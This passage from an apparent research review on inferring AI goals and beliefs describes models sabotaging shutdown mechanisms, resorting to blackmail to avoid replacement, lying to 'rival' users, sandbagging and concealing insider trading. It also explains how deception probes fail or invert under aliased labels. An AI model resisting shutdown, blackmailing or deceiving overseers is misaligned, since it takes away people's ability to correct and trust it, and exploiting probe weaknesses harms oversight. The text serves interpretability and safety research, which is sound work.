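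Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There are many, and they always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. More observation doesn't solve this, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the entire policy. To choose among these functions, Ng and Russell suggested picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, but an agent's real reward function needn't have this property.

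A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had found a recipe for changing a reward function without changing the best policy. Give every state s any number you like, its potential Φ(s). When action a takes the agent from s to a next state s′, replace the old reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the agent leaves a state, it loses what it gained by entering it, so the changes cancel along any route. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it lowers the total by the same amount whatever the agent does.

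Suppose a backup has failed and the assistant can report it or hide it. Reporting earns 0 immediately and 10 one step later, when an engineer repairs the backup. Hiding earns 5 immediately, because it avoids an awkward conversation, and 0 later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, reporting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and hiding is worth 5. Now give the state "failure reported" a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The step into that state then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the step out of it earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

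| Reward function | Choice | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the repair | Report | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Pays for the repair | Hide | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Pays for the report | Report | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Pays for the report | Hide | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The assistant reports the failure under either reward function, although we would describe the two aims quite differently.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) sets out a standard model of an agent that sometimes lapses, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its total value. With totals of 9 for reporting and 5 for hiding, the odds of reporting are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, so the assistant reports 98% of the time under both reward functions. An observer can infer from these frequencies that reporting is worth 4 more than hiding, but not which step earns the difference.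 Kang also proves that two explanations of the other 2% are statistically indistinguishable. The agent may be responding to momentary changes in each option's value that the observer can't see, or it may get some reward from varying its choices.

Economists who estimate people's preferences often avoid the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In the backup example, knowing whether the final step earns 10 or 0 would be enough. But an operator who knew that about a language model would already know most of what they wanted to find out.

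### Where the two aims part

Potential shaping is fairly harmless by itself. As long as the discount factor stays the same, the same choices are optimal under both reward functions even if the environment changes, because the formula adjusts the reward for every possible step. The problem comes from steps that never happened during training.

Suppose the company cuts its staff and nobody acts on reports any more. An assistant that aims at repairs now gets nothing for reporting and 5 for hiding, so it hides the failure. The shaping formula would give the same result, because it assigns −10 to the step from "failure reported" to "still broken", which outweighs the 9 earned for reporting. But an assistant that aims to report the truth has no such penalty, so it still gets 9 for reporting and reports the failure. During training every report led to a repair, so the missing penalty did not affect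 the assistant's behavior.

A theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a fixed environment, the choices of a partly random agent determine its reward function only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that have probability zero. The second ambiguity matters more to anyone worried about what a model will do next, because a new situation can make those events common.

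As with Aristotle's lions, more data of the same kind won't separate the two aims, but seeing how the assistant handles a failure that nobody acts on would. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, for the partly random kind of agent, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. In the example, lowering the discount factor γ to 0.4 would reduce the value of reporting to 4 for the assistant that aims at repairs, so it would hide the failure, while the other assistant would still report it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) also explains why combining behaviour from several tasks removes some of the ambiguity.

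These results are about agents that maximise some reward, and a language model may not maximise any single quantity. Without that assumption, the operator has more explanations to consider, such as a habit of reporting that serves no aim. The theorems are also about an observer who has the complete policy, whereas the operator may have only one suspicious reply.

### When the aim is known but the beliefs are not

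Even an observer who knows an AI's aim may be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict under generous assumptions. They assume that the AI acts as if guided by a causal model of the world, choosing the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, a condition they call grounding, and that the observer sees the outcomes of all the AI's possible decisions in training, including their utility to the AI.

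Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called a tablet and an injection. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have blood pressure at a particular level. In training, the tablet works for three of the five types and the injection for two. Another drug then puts every patient's blood pressure at that level. The training data don't show how the other three types would then respond, and Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fill this gap differently. Under one, the tablet now works for 80% of patients and the injection for 20%. Under the other, the tablet works for 40% and the injection for 80%. Both models fit the training data equally well, but an AI with the same aim would make opposite choices depending on which one it had learned. An unexpected choice is therefore weak evidence that the AI's aim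 was different from what people thought.

The observer can still put limits on the AI's preference. In the simplest case, where neither treatment affects blood pressure and the observer knows nothing else about the patient, the calculation is short. Let p be the share of training patients whose blood pressure was already at the new level. Let t be the share of all patients who were at that level and recovered with the tablet, and let i be the same share for the injection. The tablet's advantage, as the AI's model predicts it, must lie between

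(t − i) − (1 − p) and (t − i) + (1 − p)

The advantage is lowest if every patient not previously at that level would fail on the tablet and recover with the injection, and highest if they would all recover on the tablet and fail with the injection. In the example, p is 0.4, t is 0.4 and i is 0.2, so the advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. The range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment as the better one.

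Suppose instead that 90% of training patients were already at the new level, and that the tablet worked for 80% of them and the injection for 50%. Then t is 0.72, i is 0.45, and the range runs from 0.17 to 0.37. The AI will choose the tablet whatever its model predicts for the remaining 10%. In this simple case, the limits can settle the choice only if more than half of the training patients were already in the new condition. They are useful when that condition was common in training and one option did clearly better there.

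Data from several environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something has changed, not how, no amount of training data can rule out any decision. Small errors in the AI's model also widen the limits. With one measure of error set at 0.1, the lowest possible advantage for the tablet falls from −0.4 to −0.55.

The paper also considers an AI that has learned a proxy, a goal correlated with the intended one but distinct from it. If the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the intended goal is, the lowest possible advantage for the tablet falls to −0.64. If the observer can assume nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, it falls to −1 and the record is useless for prediction. So predicting what the AI will do requires some assumption about its aim that the record of its behaviour doesn't supply, and when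 an assistant is suspected of deception, people already disagree about its aim.

### Easy and hard candidates

The theorems show that behaviour can leave candidates undecided, but not how often it does. Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tried to measure this by giving a language model known profiles and training classifiers to recover them from its behaviour. They prompted Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (collecting wealth, staying safe, exploring, or finishing quickly) and one of nine belief systems from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. In the final version of the environment, 81% of the squares contained an encounter designed to test the character's values, such as an officer offering power in return for help with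 a corrupt scheme. Filtering left 10,338 episodes.

Picking out one of four equally likely motivations takes 2 bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions that each halve the options. The classifiers recovered 1.95 bits, with an accuracy of 98% or more. Picking out one of nine belief systems takes 3.17 bits. The best classifier recovered 0.52 bits, with an accuracy of 34%, compared with 11% for guessing.

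Starace and Soule explain the difference by how directly each trait affects behaviour. A character that wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things, and a character in a hurry takes fewer steps, so counting actions helps a lot in identifying these traits. Different belief systems often lead to the same action for different reasons. A character might help a stranger out of kindness, because it expects a favour in return, or to build a coalition. The classifier's mistakes fit this explanation, since it often labelled good and neutral characters as "true neutral". It did best on chaotic evil characters, at 59%, and worst on lawful neutral ones, at 23%.

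The four explanations of the false backup report also differ in how easy they are to test. If the assistant tends to misread long logs, it should make more mistakes as logs get longer, whether or not the truth is embarrassing. The other explanations don't predict this pattern, and an operator can check for it by counting mistakes on logs of different lengths. A tendency to deceive and a tendency to stay in role are harder to separate because both can produce the same sentence in the same conversation, and they lead to different behavior mostly in situations that seldom arise.

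The 0.52 bits is a lower limit on how much information the behaviour contains about the true belief system, because it measures only what the classifier's guesses reveal. An older type of network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, stayed at 24% however large the researchers made it. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then reached 34% on the same episodes, so the behaviour contained information that the older network had missed. Starace and Soule leave open whether a better classifier would find more or whether the remaining information never reached the characters' actions.

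One chaotic evil character was offered a job as deputy to a warden who abused prisoners, and it reported him to the authorities. The researchers suspect that Llama's safety training often softened the evil characters in this way.

The profiles were also roles assigned by a prompt. All 36 kinds of character came from one model with one set of weights, so the classifiers learned to identify which role the model had been given. Values acquired in training might be easier or harder to recover. The classifiers also did worse on characters produced by other language models, even though a blind judge found those characters about as faithful to their profiles as the first model's.

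### Resisting shutdown

A dispute about whether language models try to avoid shutdown shows how researchers can make progress with outputs alone. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports resistance rates as high as 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

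Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that behaviour like this could have several sources other than a desire to survive, which is the obvious explanation. The model may be continuing a story about a rebellious machine. Since a user had asked for the maths problems to be solved, it may also be trying to follow ambiguous instructions or applying a habit of finishing tasks that training had rewarded.

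Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tried to separate these explanations by changing one part of the situation at a time. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each condition. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning.

| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
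| Instructions say to allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Instructions also say that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% overstates how common resistance was, because the researchers also counted a model as failing to comply if it looked at a file or handed in its answers early. The new instructions in the third row also made a second change. They reminded the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

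The last two rows are the most informative. A model with a strong drive to survive should resist more when it faces deletion and still resist after finishing its work. A model disposed to finish its task should comply in both cases, once it is clear which instruction takes priority. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, so the true rate of resistance under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all their 500 runs under each of the last three conditions.

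Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation. A model could have a weak preference for staying on and still comply when given a clear instruction. Among the runs without advance instructions in which Gemini failed to comply, a third included written reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This rose to 89% of the failures when the instructions had mentioned a possible shutdown. This supports confusion as an explanation for the resistance, but it also weakens the deletion test, because a model that treats the message as a possible part of the puzzle may not treat the threat as real.

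Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that they worked less well than the instructions the two had written themselves. One of the Palisade researchers later replied that the team had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. The researcher added that Rajamanoharan and Nanda's wording hadn't stopped resistance in every model, and that a long enough search can probably find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. Gupta and colleagues do describe the original experiment as a claim about self-preservation, and they conclude that such results may not yet distinguish self-preservation from ambiguity or task completion.

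Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as self-preservation. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths is protecting itself as a means to an end, and almost any long task would give it a similar reason. Critics of the DeepMind analysis think this is the tendency to worry about, whether or not the model values its own survival. Nanda replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the prompt, the operator can add a rule that shutdown takes priority. A goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next might override that rule. The experiments support the more reassuring answer, that the goal comes from the prompt. This evidence is useful, but it covers only three models in one environment, so it is hard to generalise from.

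In another experiment, set in a simulated company, Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them their replacement would have the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, which is harder to explain by a conflict with the task. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests, and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

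Later work has looked for tests that don't depend on a dramatic threat. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a forced choice between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and explicitly doesn't treat a preference for KEEP as proof of a motive. *Existential Indifference* describes a more discriminating design by Migliarini and colleagues, who ask a model to judge whether a software upgrade is worthwhile. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. If the model invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, general caution about upgrades can't explain the difference.

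That comparison rules out one rival explanation, but the model may also argue for whichever side the prompt puts it on, as a lawyer would. Researchers could check by asking it to advise the company that sells the existing system, which gives it a side without putting its own survival at stake. If it exaggerates the switching costs as much in that role, arguing for its assigned side would explain the results just as well as self-preservation does.

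## Probes trained where two labels always agree

Developers name a probe after the labels they used to train it. If they labeled each activation by whether a statement was true, they call the result a truth probe. But training uses only the activations and a list of ones and zeros. Any other property that matched those labels on every training example would produce the same probe, so the name is partly a guess about which property the probe will track on new data.

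Suppose the developers of the backup assistant train a probe on data from a month in which the assistant reported every result correctly. They label each activation 1 if the backup succeeded and 0 if it failed. The labels would be identical if they recorded what the assistant was about to say. If the backup fails one night and the assistant reports success, a probe for what happened should score low, while a probe for what the assistant is about to say should score high. Data from the training month can't show which probe the developers have. Aristotle raised the same problem about lions: if they are all both brave and generous, a physical sign they share could indicate either trait.

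### Random labels and negated sentences

An older worry was that a probe might learn a task itself, even if the network had encoded nothing relevant. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo's training gives it no information about the random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag.

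"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random tags. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words.

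*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's control task because a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its random tag never changes. The paper argues that the best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task rather trivial and unlike natural language.

Selectivity also can't show whether the backup probe detects "the backup succeeded" or "the assistant is about to report success." Both properties have the same training labels, so accuracy and selectivity are the same for both. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the target property. But testing with random labels shows whether a probe could fit any labels, not whether it learned a different property with the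 same labels.

Research on true and false sentences produced a clear case of this. Several groups had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that one such probe failed when they inserted the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They approximated the activation for a sentence as

a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

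Here μ is the average activation for the sentence's topic, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G always points from false to true, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

If all the training sentences are affirmative, p is always 1, and true and false sentences differ only along the sum t_G + t_P. Nothing in the data separates the two parts. A probe that subtracts the average false activation from the average true one has the direction 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated sentences, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their average scores is therefore

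4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

So the probe works on negated sentences if t_G is longer than t_P, fails to separate them if the two vectors are equally long, and ranks them in reverse order if t_P is longer.

Bürger and colleagues found that in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences did not separate true negated sentences from false ones. When they trained on both kinds of sentence, they could estimate the general truth direction, t_G, by itself, and it separated true sentences from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

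Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, later repeated the comparison at every layer of a closely related model. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences was nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, it worked on both. The relative sizes of the two parts changed in a way consistent with the formula. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive part explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general part about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the general part was larger. Poulis and colleagues conclude that layer 12 happened to be halfway through a transition. Training on the same labelled sentences can therefore produce a probe for one property at one layer and for another property a few layers later.

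Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment closer to the backup example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could track either one. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which it tracks. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In later layers, it was harder to predict which answer a probe would track.

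### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies the problem in a game simple enough to record all the competing labels. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and tells a rival the opposite. Each question also comes with a freshly drawn code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter. In this example, the four labels are:

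| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The truth for an ally, the opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The model's reply, decoded into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Without the code, the model would answer with the digit itself, and a probe for the prescribed answer could just be detecting the symbol the model is about to output. Because the code changes on every trial, the letter it outputs is almost unrelated to the prescribed answer.

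Suppose a developer trains a logistic regression on ally trials, using the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. Whether the developer uses the truth or the prescribed answer as the label, each activation is paired with the secret bit, because the prescribed answer to an ally is the truth. Training therefore returns the same weights in both cases. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels on the training data perfect aliasing. If the model never makes a mistake with allies, its actual answer is a third label with the same values.

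On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, which leads to an exact relation between the probe's two grades. Both AUROCs compare the same pairs, each made of one trial where the bit is 1 and one where it is 0. For truth, the trial with bit 1 should score higher. For the prescribed answer, the trial with bit 0 should, because that is now the positive case. Every pair counts towards exactly one of the two grades, and a tie adds half to each. On rival trials, therefore,

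AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

Suppose the probe scores two rival trials with bit 1 at 0.2 and 0.7, and two with bit 0 at 0.8 and 0.6. Of the four pairs of a bit 1 trial and a bit 0 trial, only 0.7 against 0.6 has the higher score on the bit 1 trial. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer, and the two sum to 1. Jayabahu checked this relation on 751 combinations of model set-up and layer, and it held to within rounding error. This confirms only that the code works, because the relation follows from the labels regardless of what the network does.

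The relation matters for interpreting truth and deception probes that have scored below chance. Jayabahu cites an average of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, from Taufeeque and colleagues, and 0.374 for prompted deception, from Natarajan and colleagues. In the game, a truth probe that scores far below 0.5 is also a prescribed-answer probe that scores far above it, so a low score alone doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it. If the activations contained no information about the bit, the score should be close to 0.5, not 0. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the published failures, whose tasks and labels were different.

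### Training on both kinds of conversation

The obvious remedy is to add rival trials, labelled with the true bit, to the training data so that truth and the prescribed answer no longer always agree. Jayabahu calls this mixed fitting, compares it with ally fitting on the same activations, and tests both probes on about 150 held-out rival trials per run.

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and lost 1 for lying to an ally and 2 for telling a rival the truth. After training, it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 over three training runs, and the mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 in all three. The table shows these results and those from some of the other set-ups.

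| Model | Lied to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with the original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
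| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probe still worked at layer 16 of 42, but in one of the three runs its score had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 and 0.008 by layer 27. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the middle layers followed the correct answer and later ones sometimes followed the output.

The last two models in the table gave rivals the same value every time, as Jayabahu found by splitting their answers by the true bit. That value was wrong about half the time because the bit was 0 about half the time, which made the models look as if they sometimes lied. Their ally-fitted probes did not invert, scoring 0.815 and 0.969, although the labels were exactly as aliased as before. Perhaps these models had no strong representation of the prescribed answer for the probe to pick up because they never learned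 to flip the bit for rivals, but Jayabahu doesn't test this. Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will follow, so the probe may still follow the right one.

A model's behaviour gives some indication of how its ally-fitted probe will score. In the main comparisons, whenever a model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, its probe scored at most 0.056 at the final layer. But reliable lying isn't necessary for a low score, since the instructed Gemma lied to rivals only 79.7% of the time and its probe scored 0.015.

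The mixed-fitted probe is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would rank rival trials correctly but ally trials backwards. The cosine between the two probes' directions also rules out a reversal. Cosine is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, and it was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer of four reward-trained models.

The mixed-fitted probe also can't be combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role. Together they determine the truth, but a weighted sum of the two can't recover it, because a prescribed answer of 1 would have to raise the score when an ally asks and lower it when a rival asks, and a weight can't change sign between trials. The probe must be using some other information about the bit.

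The comparison shows that the bit can still be read from the final layer. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels, because the mixed-fitted probe was trained on 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe on about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of lies, and an operator who has never caught the model lying doesn't have any.

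### When the labels nearly agree

Many deception probes use labels that record which instruction the model received, as Bajwa and Poesio's did. Such a probe might follow the instruction to deceive or the deception itself. Jayabahu derives how often these labels agree when both instructions are equally common and the deceptive one calls for a lie. Let h be the share of trials on which the model lies under the honest instruction, and d the share on which it lies under the deceptive one. The labels agree whenever the model obeys, so the rate of agreement is

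½[(1 − h) + d]

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the instruction and behavior labels agreed on about 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B followed the standard instructions on every trial, so the two labels always agreed.

An obedient model therefore makes it harder to find out what the probe detects. If the labels agree on 99% of trials, a developer needs about 2,500 trials to expect 25 where they differ. Where Jayabahu had enough disobedient trials to check, the results were inconsistent. Jayabahu trained probes on four wordings of the instruction and tested them on a fifth, where they should give higher scores when the model actually lied. The AUROC was 0.607 for one held-out wording and 0.080 for another, so the second probe mostly gave higher scores when the model had disobeyed and told the truth.

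### Refitting a probe or freezing it

Aliasing also complicates comparisons between two prompts or two versions of a model. A developer might train a new probe for each version, check it on held-out honest examples, and then test it on lies. If the scores on lies differ, either the network has changed what it represents or the new probe tracks a different property, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

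Jayabahu tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions about what to do with rivals. The mildest was to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strongest was to always lie. The weights were the same throughout. Jayabahu trained a separate probe on ally trials for each instruction, and these probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Jayabahu also applied one probe, trained under a reference instruction, to the other 14 instructions without retraining it, and its AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

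The gap was largest under the strongest instruction. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The developer could not have found this problem with the usual check on held-out data. The difference in behaviour between prompts doesn't explain the refitted scores. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals almost equally often, 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

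The frozen probe, whose direction was found under another prompt, still ranked the true bits almost perfectly. It is therefore hard to believe that a strongly worded prompt makes the model conceal the truth internally, though someone who saw only the refitted score of 0.080 might report that. But the activations did change with the wording, and Jayabahu didn't test other reference instructions.

A frozen probe can also make information seem missing when it is present. Jayabahu took directions from mixed-fitted probes in the original game and applied them to a version in which the model has to work out the bit. On one Gemma model the score fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. Both scores are worth reporting, because a frozen probe tests whether a particular direction still separates the cases, while a refitted one tests whether any direction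 the training procedure can find separates them.

Probe scores are also hard to compare between models that behave differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, ally-fitted probes scored 0.000 after reward training but 0.985 to 0.998 when the model was merely instructed to lie, in a version of the game without the letter code. The instructed model played worse, lying on only 73.5% of rival trials and answering allies correctly on 90.2%, so the gap may not show that rewarding deception hides the truth in a way that requesting it doesn't. Jayabahu found eight pairs in other model families in which both versions played perfectly, and in every pair both probes scored 0.000.

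### What the recovered bit might be

Mixed fitting rules out the prescribed answer as the property the probe follows. It doesn't establish that the probe follows what the model represents as true, because other properties still agree with truth on every training example. The most obvious is the digit that states the bit in the system prompt, which the network may copy to the final layer regardless of how it uses it. In the reward-trained Gemma, the mixed-fitted probe already scored 1.000 at layer 4, which is very early for the network to have computed anything more elaborate than a copy of the digit.

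To test this, Jayabahu replaced the stated bit with a small comparison. One prompt states that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0, but the prompt never gives its value. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could decode which queue was larger and the direction of the rule. The truth probe couldn't combine these two facts itself, so its later success suggests that the network had combined them by layer 24.

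This makes direct copying an unlikely explanation in that model. But in one run the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly. The simple game produced a model that lied consistently while the truth remained perfectly readable. Three attempts to train models by reward on the harder task failed, so nobody has yet shown the same result for a truth that the model has to infer.

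The comparison task also shows how easily training data can contain another aliased label. When the rule always gave 1 if the first number was larger, "the bit is 1" and "the first number is larger" had the same values on every trial. A probe trained on those trials scored 1.000 at layer 8. Jayabahu then froze the probe and reversed the rule, and its score at layers 16 and 20 was 0.000. Training on allies and rivals together would not have helped, because "the first number is larger" matches the truth for both. Varying the rule separated the two labels, but other aliased labels may remain. Bürger and colleagues found a similar problem with sentences. After they removed both of their directions from the activations, true and false statements about cities were still separable, apparently because some features correlate with truth only within one topic.

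Separating two labels doesn't identify a unique truth direction, because many boundaries can classify the same training examples perfectly. Logistic regression's bias toward small weights determines which one it returns.

Even a probe that decodes the right property may be reading information that the model doesn't use. Jayabahu added the mixed-fitted direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied, at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical length of an activation, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In an instructed Gemma, changing the strength of the ally-fitted direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93% on rival trials where the bit was 1. The mixed-fitted direction, though the better probe for truth, moved that share only between 37% and 52%.

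### Correct answers and endorsed answers

The game makes the two labels agree by design, but they can also almost always agree in ordinary data. For example, developers often train probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. A model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so such a probe might detect either correctness or the model's own judgement.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models of up to 14 billion parameters answer maths problems and questions about film actors, then separately asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. The probes used activations from the end of the answer, before that question. The two labels differ when a model rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one, so these cases can show which label a probe tracks. A probe that tracks correctness should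 score the rejected correct answers higher, while one that tracks self-judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher.

Lu trained probes on correctness labels alone in one subject and tested them on the conflicting cases in the other. In all eight tests, endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher than rejected correct ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Correctness and self-judgement are exact opposites in these cases, so, as in the game, a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. The same probes therefore had AUROCs from 0.126 to 0.433 for detecting correctness.

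Lu then tried to separate the two properties. Lu computed a direction for correctness by comparing correct with wrong answers, first among those the model endorsed and then among those it rejected, and averaging the two differences. For self-judgement, Lu compared endorsed with rejected answers in the same way, first among correct answers and then among wrong ones. When tested on the other subject, the self-judgement direction scored above chance in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, from 0.167 to 0.441.

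This result is less encouraging than Jayabahu's or Bürger and colleagues', because separating the labels did not produce a usable probe for the property the developers wanted. The reason may be that a model can't check its answers against the correct ones. It can represent how well supported or familiar an answer seems, and it bases its judgement on that, so it may represent an undetected mistake in much the same way as a correct answer. Lu used only confident judgements, on questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use.

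For the backup assistant, a probe that tracks self-judgement might be more useful than one that tracks correctness. An assistant that misread the log and one that is deceiving the employee both give a false report, but only the first believes its report. Self-judgement labels are hard to get, however. Lu obtained them by asking the models what they believed, and a model that deceives about the backup may also deceive when someone asks whether its report was correct.

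## What deception probes respond to besides deception

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained them on Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta. One training set used the instructed pairs that Bajwa and Poesio later borrowed, in which the same true sentence follows an honest or a deceptive instruction, so its labels have the same aliasing problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless write, in a passage that Bajwa and Poesio quote, that the difference within a pair "should represent the model's 'intent' to complete the fact deceptively". A second training set gave the model a character with an incentive to lie. In one scenario, which Gupta and colleagues reproduce, an athlete hides a twisted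 ankle from a coach.

The tests were quite unlike the instructed pairs. In one, the model concealed insider trading. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. Learning only how Llama represents simple facts would not explain why the probe responds to concealed insider trading, so it must have learned something fairly general from the instructed pairs.

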